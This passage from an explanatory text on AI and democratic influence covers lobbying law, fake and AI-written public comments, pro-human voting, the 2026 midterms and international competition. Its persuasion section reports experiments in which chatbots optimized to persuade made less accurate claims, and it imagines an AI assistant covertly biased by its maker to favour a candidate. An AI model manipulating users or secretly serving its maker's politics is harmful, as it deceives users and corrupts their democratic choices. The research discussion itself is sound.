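Cooling-off periods restrict lobbying by former officials. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former members of the House must wait one. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. The lobbyists presumably knew as much about policy as before, so clients seem to have been paying for access.

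A former senator can still advise an AI company on strategy during the two-year lobbying ban, as long as someone else contacts the officials. Florida makes its former senior officials wait six years, which gives their contacts more time to leave government. But a longer wait might deter some technical experts from taking government jobs, and governments need them to regulate AI.

Public campaign finance gives candidates another source of money instead of restricting private money. New York City matches the first $250 that a resident gives to a participating candidate for mayor at eight to one, so a $250 donation brings the candidate $2,250. At that rate, about 3,600 donors would raise the $8.2 million that Leading the Future's side spent against Bores, who was running for Congress, where matching funds weren't available. The Supreme Court allows voluntary public funding, but in 2011 it struck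 down an Arizona law that gave candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spent more, so a government can't promise to match whatever a super PAC spends.

Of these options, public funding gives politicians the strongest reason to care about people with little money. A candidate who depends on 3,600 small donors has to find and persuade them. Taxpayers bear the cost, and some of the money goes to candidates with no chance of winning.

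### The Montana plan

Jeff Mangan, a former Montana campaign regulator, has proposed a way around Citizens United. States create companies and decide what powers they have, such as the power to own land or sue. Under his plan, Montana would rewrite its company law to stop granting companies the power to spend money on elections. Companies formed in other states would face the same restriction when they operated in Montana. Supporters say this would not violate a company's right to speak, because the company would lack the power to do the spending that the right protects.

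Opponents reply that a state can't achieve indirectly what the constitution forbids it to do directly. Courts often stop governments from making a benefit conditional on the recipient giving up free speech, and they might see a company charter as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on company spending in referendums, and held that speech does not lose protection because its source is a company. In 2012 it overturned Montana's century-old ban on company election spending. That law prohibited the spending, while the plan would withhold the power to spend, and the plan's success would depend on whether judges thought this difference mattered.

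In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court rejected the plan's first version, a proposed constitutional amendment, because it combined changes that voters had a right to consider separately. Its sponsors then rewrote it as an ordinary law, Initiative 194, which the legislature could repeal by a simple majority. Legislators in other states, including Hawaii, introduced bills based on the idea in 2026.

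Even if courts accepted it, the plan would do little to limit the AI industry's political spending. Four people gave roughly nine tenths of the money raised by Leading the Future's network, and the plan would not stop people from spending their own money. It would restrict Anthropic's gifts more directly, but Anthropic already forbids their use in elections. The plan would be more useful against money routed through new corporations and against companies such as Meta, which the Los Angeles Times said planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

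### Spending caps in Canada

Canada limits what outside groups may spend on elections. In Harper v. Canada (2004), its Supreme Court upheld the limits partly because wealthy groups could otherwise dominate political debate and stop other people from being heard, a reason that American courts reject. Canada also bans companies and unions from giving money to federal parties and candidates.

During Canada's 2021 federal election campaign, an outside group could spend up to C$525,700, including no more than C$4,506 in any one district. Think Big spent more than 2,000 times that district limit against Bores. A Canadian version of Leading the Future could still hire lobbyists and buy advertisements long before the election, because the caps apply only to the campaign and a few months beforehand. It could also split into several groups, although the law forbids doing so to avoid the limits.

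Politicians write these caps and may use them to protect themselves. Ontario limited political advertising by outside groups to C$600,000 in the year before an election, while political parties faced a limit only in the last six months. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada struck the rule down because it let parties drown out other voices. A government under pressure from AI companies could use a badly designed cap in the same way against unions or citizens' groups.

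### Fake comments and machine-written letters

Officials also judge public opinion by the messages they receive, and these are easy to fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

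Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, for example by offering them gift cards, but most of these firms copied or invented names and faked people's consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit over 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under made-up names.

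Three of the marketing firms paid a total of $4.4 million in penalties and returned earnings. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so they paid nothing. Any rule that punishes only the people who send fake messages lets a client buy public support cheaply without asking how the contractor found it.

Much of the 2017 fraud was crude. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that combined the same few phrases with different synonyms. Language models make fake comments much harder to detect this way because they can write each one from scratch. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on an Idaho health care proposal, and then told the government which ones they were. His comments made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to identify them did no better than chance.

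The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether such messages also work on legislators. In 2020 they sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators on six issues, including gun control, abortion and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest using the students' emails as examples. Legislators' offices answered 17.3 percent of the human emails and 15.4 percent of the machine-written ones. On three of the issues, the response rates did not differ significantly.

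The experiment shows that most offices treated a machine-written email as they would treat a voter's. It doesn't show that the emails changed any legislator's vote, since a reply may be only a form letter from a staff member. GPT-3, which wrote the emails, was a much weaker writer than current models. Replying to such emails also takes staff time away from real constituents.

AI-assisted campaigns have since targeted real decisions. In June 2025 the air quality agency for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. A consultant had organised many of them through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for such campaigns. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and at least three said they had not written the comments in their names. The sample was too small to estimate how many comments were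 false. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, though its members also had other reasons to object, such as the cost of new appliances.

In Britain, a service called Objector has offered to help residents oppose building projects. For £45, its AI studies a planning application and drafts an objection based on planning policy. The senders are real people who want to object and who, without AI, might have needed to hire a planning consultant, as the developer probably did. But if every application attracts hundreds of detailed objections, planning officers will need either more time to read them or an AI system to read what another AI wrote on residents' behalf.

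### Identity checks, labels and registration

Identity checks are the best remedy for messages sent in other people's names. An agency could send a confirmation link to each email address and reject comments that nobody confirms. This would have exposed many of the copied names in the FCC case, but the college student could have created email accounts for his invented people. Checking official identity documents would be more effective, but would also discourage comments from people who have no documents or who fear their employer. Researchers have proposed digital credentials that prove someone is a unique human without revealing their identity. No such system is widely used yet, and people could still sell the use of their credentials.

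American agencies don't always need to know who wrote a comment on a proposed rule. They have to respond to significant arguments, and 10,000 copies of an argument don't legally count for more than one. An agency could therefore accept anonymous comments for their content and require identity checks only when someone wants the number of comments to count as evidence of public support.

Labels that say "written with AI" seem less useful. Once most people use AI to correct or draft their letters, nearly every letter will carry the label. It might also lead officials to discount letters from people who need the most help with writing, such as recent immigrants. Dishonest senders would leave it off, and no software can reliably prove that they used AI. An official would learn more from a label that names whoever paid for the campaign. With such a label, the board in the Los Angeles case could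 have learned before its vote who had hired the consultant.

A law could also forbid AI to act as a registered lobbyist. This would change almost nothing at the federal level, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act already defines a lobbyist as an individual. That definition leaves a gap, because a person normally counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying. If software writes 5,000 letters to congressional staff and an employee spends an hour a week approving them, the company may have no lobbyist to register.

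The law's spending thresholds have a similar problem. A company that lobbies with its own staff needn't register if it spends less than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. At 10 cents a letter, it could send nearly 160,000 letters a quarter without registering. Legislators could fix this by counting contacts instead of money or working hours, and by treating each message that software sends as a contact by the company that uses it. They could also require a named employee to take responsibility for each campaign, so that investigators would have someone to question even if that employee hadn't read every letter.

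### The person behind the machine

American law could deny AI systems any right to free speech without affecting most AI lobbying. If a tenant asks an AI system to write to her senator about rent, the letter expresses her opinion, and she has the same right to send it as if a friend or a lawyer had written it. The Constitution also protects her senator's freedom to read it. Laws that deny AI legal personhood don't change this, because she is the one exercising the right.

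It is less clear that the First Amendment protects a message no person chose. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That lawsuit concerned a chatbot's conversations with a teenager who later died. A company that tells an AI system to oppose a bill, by contrast, has made a political choice, even if it never sees the letters the system writes.

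Governments have more freedom to limit the quantity of speech than its content. In 1949, the Supreme Court let a city ban loud sound trucks from its streets, whatever their message. In 1984, it held that the Constitution gives people no right to make officials listen to them. A legislature could therefore probably accept only one submission per person on each proposal. This would restrict a company that used an AI system to write a million letters much more than a million people who each wrote one.

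Bluman v. FEC (2011) suggests another approach. Two foreign citizens living legally in New York wanted to give money to candidates and print leaflets supporting them. A federal court upheld the ban on foreign election spending, reasoning that a country may exclude people outside its political community from activities that form part of democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. AI systems are also outside that community, so a ban on election spending by AI might survive on the same grounds.

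The comparison works best for software that controls money without a human behind it, such as software running a company with no members, and badly for the tenant, who belongs to the community and is using a tool. The decision also covered spending for and against candidates, and left open whether Congress could ban foreigners from speaking about issues, which are the subject of most comments and letters to officials.

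An FEC rule accompanying the foreign ban may be a more useful model. An American company with foreign owners may spend money on elections, but no foreigner may take part in deciding how. Congress could similarly require humans to decide how a company spends its political money. As with other human sign-off rules, a manager could still approve whatever list of candidates the AI proposed. Broader restrictions may not survive in court. Minnesota banned election spending by companies with even small foreign shareholdings, and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect.

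Rules on AI lobbying could also burden small groups more than large companies. If registration, identity checks and record-keeping cost every organisation $20,000 a year, that would be 40 percent of the budget of a tenants' group that spends $50,000, but less than 0.1 percent of what Meta spends on federal lobbying. A complete ban on AI-written letters would be worse for the tenants, because Meta could go back to its human lobbyists.

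Legislators could exempt small groups, but a large company could then get around the rules by funding many of them. The exemption would have to depend on where a group's money comes from as well as how much it spends. A tenants' association funded by its members' subscriptions could use AI freely, while one that gets most of its money from a single company would have to register and name that company.

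## Voting for human interests

Voters still choose who writes the law, which is why political money matters. People who want to preserve human influence could elect legislators who share that aim, and those legislators could then pass any of the rules described so far. Pro-human voting means choosing candidates, parties or ballot measures in order to preserve human influence, but the term has no settled definition. Different people might use it for a vote to stop AI from owning property, to block a local data centre, or to give every citizen a share of AI profits.

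Votes of any of these kinds change people's lives only if four steps succeed. Voters have to care enough about human influence to choose a candidate on that basis, candidates have to commit to something specific, the winners have to pass a law, and an agency has to enforce it. Suppose residents of the mill town want a national law requiring the mill to keep 200 workers. If the steps have chances of 60, 50, 30 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed, the law has a 6.3 percent chance of protecting anyone. A campaign that raised the first chance to 90 percent would increase the overall chance to only 9.5 percent. Doubling the winners' chance of passing the law would increase it to 12.6 percent.

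Each step can fail even if the others work. A resident who wants the law may vote for its opponent because she prefers his health policy. A candidate can promise "guardrails", which commits him to almost nothing. A governor can veto the bill, as California's and Colorado's did when legislators tried to require human drivers in delivery vehicles. The agency may be unable to act, as happened to the FEC when it lost its quorum in 2025.

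### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the closest thing to a shared platform. Its supporters wrote it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026) in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Hardin works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and helped organise the coalition.

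The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Its demands include no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms.

The declaration's supporters have little else in common. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, also endorsed it. This makes the declaration hard to dismiss as partisan. But a teachers' union and a conservative family institute that agree humans should stay in charge can still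 disagree about raising taxes to pay for more teachers. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

The declaration came with a poll, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February. In the main question, respondents chose between two statements. As the institute summarises them, Statement A described AI that serves people without replacing them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights and companies held accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred A by 80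 percent to 10. Those who had voted for Trump in 2024 preferred it by 73 percent to 14.

The choice was rather lopsided, because Statement A combined six attractive aims and, in the institute's summary, mentioned no downsides. A parent who worried only about chatbots befriending her children had good reason to choose it, even if she was happy for AI to run a paper mill. A question that named a price, such as whether shoppers would pay 5 percent more for groceries to keep human cashiers, would probably have produced a closer result.

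Some of the narrower questions are more informative. By 77 percent to 11, respondents wanted people to decide what to delegate to AI and to be able to stop it, rather than give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. Other questions were worded so that few people would disagree. For example, 72 percent agreed that AI companies should not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, but "undue" already means that the influence is improper.

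The poll's stated margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, because the institute weighted the answers by age, education, past vote and other characteristics. That margin is far too small to explain a 70-point gap. The wording and the sponsor's interest in the result are bigger reasons for caution. The institute called the findings "a clear mandate for policymakers" while running an advertising campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million.

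### How highly voters rank AI

Agreement with a principle matters little to a politician unless people will change their votes over it. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported that 44 percent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent. AI was very important to 54 percent of voters supporting Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those supporting Republicans, a wider partisan gap than in the institute's main question.

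Polls have ranked AI very differently as an election issue. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 percent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone between 1 and 19 October, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. But NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that an Emerson poll in September put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's decisions.

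Much of the disagreement comes from pollsters asking different questions. Pew's percentages imply that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. A voter can be among the 44 percent who said this about AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices, and then the Times poll would not count her. A candidate probably loses few votes by supporting AI regulation but is unlikely to win many by campaigning on little else.

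### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores came close to testing that proposition in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for advanced AI. He ran on mandatory safety testing of the most capable models and later added his AI dividend. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that he lost to Micah Lasher, who had 39 percent to his 35 with most of the votes counted. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* put Bores at 34 percent and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, third with about 11.

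The race was a poor referendum on AI regulation, although heavy spending by AI groups on both sides made it look like one. Lasher had the support of the state's governor and of the outgoing congressman, Jerry Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help him. Lasher also supported a national moratorium on building data centres and a wage insurance programme, so a voter who cared about human influence could reasonably have chosen either man. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

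It isn't clear whether the industry's attacks hurt Bores. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 percent the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May had him at most four points behind, and some had him ahead. The attacks brought him national press coverage and persuaded AI safety donors to spend more on his behalf, but he might also have gained because voters got to know him.

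### The November midterms

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents the result partly as a rejection of the AI industry. It cites candidates who exploited unease about data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a major state AI law, also won seats in the House.

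The Cato Institute thinks AI mattered to many voters but did not decide the election. Voters had plenty of other reasons to vote against Republicans. The war with Iran was deeply unpopular and had raised energy prices, and polls consistently found that voters cared most about the cost of living. Brown lost his seat in 2024 after the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $40 million against him, and won in 2026 while criticising data centres. It is hard to tell how much his new message helped, because the national mood had also changed.

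Exit polls seem to support Miller and colleagues. About 55 percent of Ohio voters and 57 percent of Texas voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute. NDTV Profit reports that two thirds of voters nationally told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Party loyalty outweighed opposition to data centres, at least for these voters.

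The win rates of candidates backed by the AI networks are also weak evidence of whether the networks' money affected results. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so it would have had a good record even if its money had changed nothing.

A better test would compare candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates who did not. Suppose Democrats gained 8 points where nobody mentioned data centres and 9 points where the party's candidates campaigned against them. That issue might account for one point, which is enough to decide a close race but far too little to explain the national result. Neither Miller and colleagues nor the Cato Institute makes such a comparison.

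Ballot measures are easier to interpret because each covers one subject. Stan reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. More than half of the successful measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute, and they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. Even so, the results are strong evidence that voters will restrict AI infrastructure when they get the chance.

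A vote against a data centre is weaker evidence that people were voting for human influence, because people also object to data centres over noise, water use and electricity bills. Even if a mill town voted to keep one out, the mill could still replace its workers with software running in a data centre 500 miles away.

### From winning to legislating

The new Congress will find it much easier to hold hearings about AI than to regulate it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, whose administration prefers self-regulation, can then veto them, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Leading the Future can therefore protect the industry from federal rules without a majority in Congress, as long as enough senators will block them.

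States can act sooner, and their legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two sessions, according to the Cato Institute. But the federal framework that Leading the Future wants would override stricter state laws, so voters who elect sympathetic state legislators also have reason to care what Congress does.

Winning candidates may also interpret their promises loosely. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" to make AI careful and transparent. That phrase could describe almost any AI bill, including a weak one that overrides stronger state laws. Donors face the same uncertainty. Leading the Future backed Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state regulations that its funders opposed.

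Voters could ask for a promise that is easier to check. Since the 1980s, the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform has asked politicians to sign a written pledge to oppose income tax increases, and most Republicans in Congress have signed. The pledge has been effective partly because recorded votes show who broke it. Voters could use the same records to check a pledge to "vote against any bill that lets an insurer refuse treatment without a doctor's review", which they couldn't do with a pledge to "keep humans in charge". However, a more specific pledge is likely to win support from fewer members of a coalition as broad as the declaration's.

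### AI that persuades voters

Voting protects people's interests only if they can form their own views of what those interests are. Recent experiments suggest that AI could interfere with how people form these views, although not yet on a scale that would decide most elections.

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted opposing voters by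 about 10 points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and telling it how to argue did so by up to 27 percent. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims. A model optimised in every way the researchers tested moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In one part of the study, between a third and a half of the original effect remained a month later.

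A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the participant something. But donating is still different from changing one's vote, which may involve decades-old loyalties.

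The main limitation of these studies is that participants had agreed to talk with the AI, while most people ignore political messages in real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits persuade almost nobody on average in general elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), which Kalla co-wrote, estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people. This is somewhat less than the cost of conventional campaigning, which is about $100 per voter persuaded.

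The number of votes an AI system can change depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, 5 percent of them agree to talk with a campaign's chatbot, and 3 percent of those change their vote, so the campaign gains 150 votes. If 60 percent of voters already ask an AI assistant about politics, and the company that runs it makes it favour one candidate, that candidate gains 1,800 votes at the same rate of persuasion. Rival campaigns would also find the assistant harder to counter than each other's chatbots if nobody had noticed its bias.

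None of this appears to have happened in November. The Cato Institute notes that AI disinformation failed to disrupt the midterms, despite warnings, and credits discerning voters. This is reassuring about fake videos and invented news, but it is weaker evidence about private conversations, which outsiders can't see. The British experiment suggests that arguments that look like ordinary information can change people's views a lot.

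### Whether votes keep their force

Even if voters know what they want, elect people who agree with them and get the laws they asked for, they still depend on the government to obey those laws. One theory of why governments gave ordinary people the vote suggests that they may not always do so. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that nineteenth-century elites shared power because they feared revolution. A promise of better treatment would not have satisfied the poor, since the elites could have broken it once the danger passed, while the right to vote was harder to take back.

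AI could remove the danger that made the promise necessary. A state that gets its revenue from machines and its security from automated police has less to fear from an angry public. It might keep holding elections out of habit or principle, but it would lose little by cancelling them or ignoring their results.

Researchers disagree about whether the oil states that Kulveit and colleagues cite support this argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. He estimated that the most dependent countries lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces, while its citizens miss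 some of the social changes that usually come with economic growth.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to this method because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that a comparison can't capture, such as a history of weak government. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. On the whole, the countries did not, and some tests suggested that they became slightly more democratic.

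Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long historical record makes it hard to see a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took control of the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Oil became an obstacle to democracy only after that. If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the AI systems would be more like the oil states of the 1980s than one that had to tax private companies, although in the second case the companies might hold the power instead.

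Ross's later review, *What Have We Learned About the Resource Curse?* (2015), concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. That is different from turning democracies into dictatorships, as Norway's case shows. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, so its voters and courts were already able to control oil revenue when it found its first large oilfield in 1969. Successive governments have saved most of this revenue in a public fund and limited how much they may spend each year. They have also kept taxes high, so Norway has largely continued to depend on its taxpayers.

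Alaska is a harder test because its residents pay no state income tax. The state invests part of its oil revenue and pays each resident an annual dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000. He became very unpopular and abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later. Evidently, Alaskans could still punish a politician who reduced their income, even though they contributed little to the state's budget. But Alaska belongs to a larger country whose courts and army protect its elections, and no world government would do the same for the United States.

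Qatar suggests a less comfortable outcome. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its population and do most of its work, so the state needs relatively little labour from its citizens. It gives those citizens generous benefits but few political rights. They elected most of an advisory council for the first time in 2021, but about 90 percent of voters in a 2024 referendum approved ending such elections. Qatar also shows that people can be needed and still lack influence. Its economy would collapse without migrant workers, but employers can replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who protest.

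Even the richest oil states still depend on people's work, so none of them shows whether elections would survive once human soldiers and officials are no longer needed. Voters in democracies therefore have the most reason to secure lasting protections, such as shares in AI companies, before that happens.

### An AI representative for everyone

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), written in about an hour and a half, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests giving everyone an AI representative that advises them and acts in their interests, instead of trying to keep people economically necessary. The "intelligence curse" is the worry that people will lose influence when their labour loses its value, named by analogy with the oil curse.

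The representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a large fund does. It could also warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company, if voters were losing control of a democracy, or if she was about to make a mistake by her own standards. It might read every candidate's record for the mill town's residents, compare the records with what the residents care about, and tell them which promises were empty. Greenblatt thinks such advisers would resolve most of the problem if they were competitive with other AI systems and arrived before people had lost their power.

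An adviser that secretly favours its maker would do the opposite, as the persuasion experiments suggest. Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. These firms would compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. The AI companies could still charge for access, so they might keep most of their profits. Inspectors would check that the companies provided access properly, and separate safeguards would stop people from using the models to build biological weapons. Greenblatt compares this to rules that make telephone companies open their networks to competitors. No country requires interoperability for AI.

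Commenters on his post doubted that the representatives would be equal. One imagined being represented by an older model while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better one, and expected that his representative would come to agree with the government. Unequal spending alone could produce a similar gap. If each of the mill town's 8,000 residents spent $20 a month on an adviser, they would spend a total of $1.9 million a year, while the mill could spend $10 million on a single dispute.

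The residents could narrow this gap by pooling their efforts. Their advisers could agree on one position, divide up the research and tell everyone when to attend a council meeting. Another commenter pointed out that rival groups with powerful AI, including governments and companies, would often want different changes to the law. The residents might find allies among the mill's competitors, for example.

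A more basic reply is that advice doesn't create bargaining power. One commenter asked what a representative could do for a manual worker replaced by robots, who would have nothing to bargain with. He also argued that the advisers would come too late. Before AI is good enough to replace most people, skilled lawyers and officials will use it better than ordinary citizens do. Once it is good enough to make up for the citizens' lack of skill, it can also do their jobs. He suspected that governments would then interfere with the advisers, perhaps by requiring them to be more loyal to the law than to their users and then rewriting the law.

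This objection is strongest for people who have no work, property or meaningful vote. Most citizens of democracies are not yet in that position, and many of them use their votes and savings badly because they lack the time to use them well. An adviser could help them, including the retired teacher who ignores her fund's shareholder votes. It could also advise the papermakers to bargain for shares in the mill while the owners still need their labour, even if that means a smaller pay rise. After the mill has automated, they would have nothing to offer the owners for those shares and would have to get them by voting.

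## Competition between countries and pressure to repeal

Legislators can repeal any law that voters win, and better AI will give them more reason to. Suppose the mill town gets its law requiring the mill to keep 200 workers, who cost $10 million a year. The mill makes 200,000 tonnes of paper a year, so the law adds $50 to the cost of a tonne. A foreign mill without workers avoids that cost, but at first it can't undercut the town's mill because shipping its paper costs $60 a tonne. A few years later, AI runs the foreign machines at speeds that would be unsafe with people nearby, which saves another $20 a tonne. The foreign paper is now $10 a tonne cheaper, including shipping, and the town's mill starts to lose customers even though nobody has broken or changed the law.

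The owners can then ask for an exemption, move production abroad or close. The council depends on the mill's taxes, so it will probably support the exemption. If the mill closes instead, the law loses its main defenders, the mill's workers, because the staffing rule no longer helps them.

Legislators often narrow a rule before they abolish it, as Oregon did with its ban on self-service petrol. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a self-propelled road vehicle, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. In 1878 Parliament cut the distance to 20 yards and dropped the national requirement for a flag. By the time it exempted light vehicles in 1896, French and German firms were already selling cars.

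### What slower growth costs a country

A whole country can fall behind in the same way as the mill. Suppose two countries each have an economy of $1 trillion. One restricts AI heavily and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other grows by 6 percent. After 20 years, their economies are worth about $1.49 trillion and $3.21 trillion. If both then spend 3 percent of their income on defence, the slower-growing country spends about $45 billion a year and the faster-growing one about $96 billion. The slower-growing country would have to spend about 6.5 percent of its income to match the other's defence budget.

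Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to push governments towards using AI in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. They warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the states whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

But few of the rules proposed so far would reduce growth by anything close to four percentage points. Rules that reduced growth from 6 percent to 5.5 would leave the economy about 9 percent smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. Voters might resent that, but it would hardly leave the country defenceless. The loss depends on which work the law reserves for humans, and would be largest for what Restrepo calls bottlenecks.

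### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to restrict AI. In the table, A's payoff comes first, and x is the payoff to a country that leaves AI unrestricted while the other restricts it.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 4, 4 | 0, x |
| **A does not restrict** | x, 0 | 2, 2 |

If x is 3, each country wants to restrict AI only if the other does. When B restricts, A gets 4 by restricting and 3 by not restricting. When B doesn't restrict, A gets 0 by restricting and 2 by not restricting. Both countries do best if both restrict, but A will risk restricting only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

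If x is 5, each country does better by leaving AI unrestricted, whatever the other does. A now gets 5 instead of 4 when B restricts AI, and still gets 2 instead of 0 when B doesn't. Both countries end up with 2, although each would have had 4 if both had restricted AI. Trust no longer helps, because even a country that is certain its rival will restrict AI gets more by leaving its own unrestricted.

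The advantage a country could gain by repealing its restrictions on AI will probably grow as AI improves. Two governments could sign an agreement in 2030 that both sincerely want to keep, and by 2040 each could have reason to break it, even if neither country's people wanted anything different.

Davidson is more hopeful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that countries can sustain stable cooperation because they make this choice repeatedly. The payoffs partly support his argument. If x is 5, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first year. If its rival then stops restricting AI too, both get 2 instead of 4 in every later year. Breaking the agreement then benefits only a government that values each year less than a third as much as the year before.

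This reasoning assumes that the rival notices and can still respond. If a secret three-year lead let one country disable the other's defences or permanently take over its main industries, the other might have no later chance to punish it.

### Making it less profitable to hold out

Governments can try to lower x. If x is 5, any measure that lowers it by more than 1 removes the unrestricted country's reason to take advantage of the other country. If better AI raises x to 8, the measure has to lower it by more than 4.

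A country can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. The EU's AI Act already covers some foreign companies when people in the Union use the output of their systems. A company that earns $300 million a year in a large market will probably accept a rule that costs it $100 million. It will leave a country where it earns $20 million over the same rule, so small countries need to adopt the rule together.

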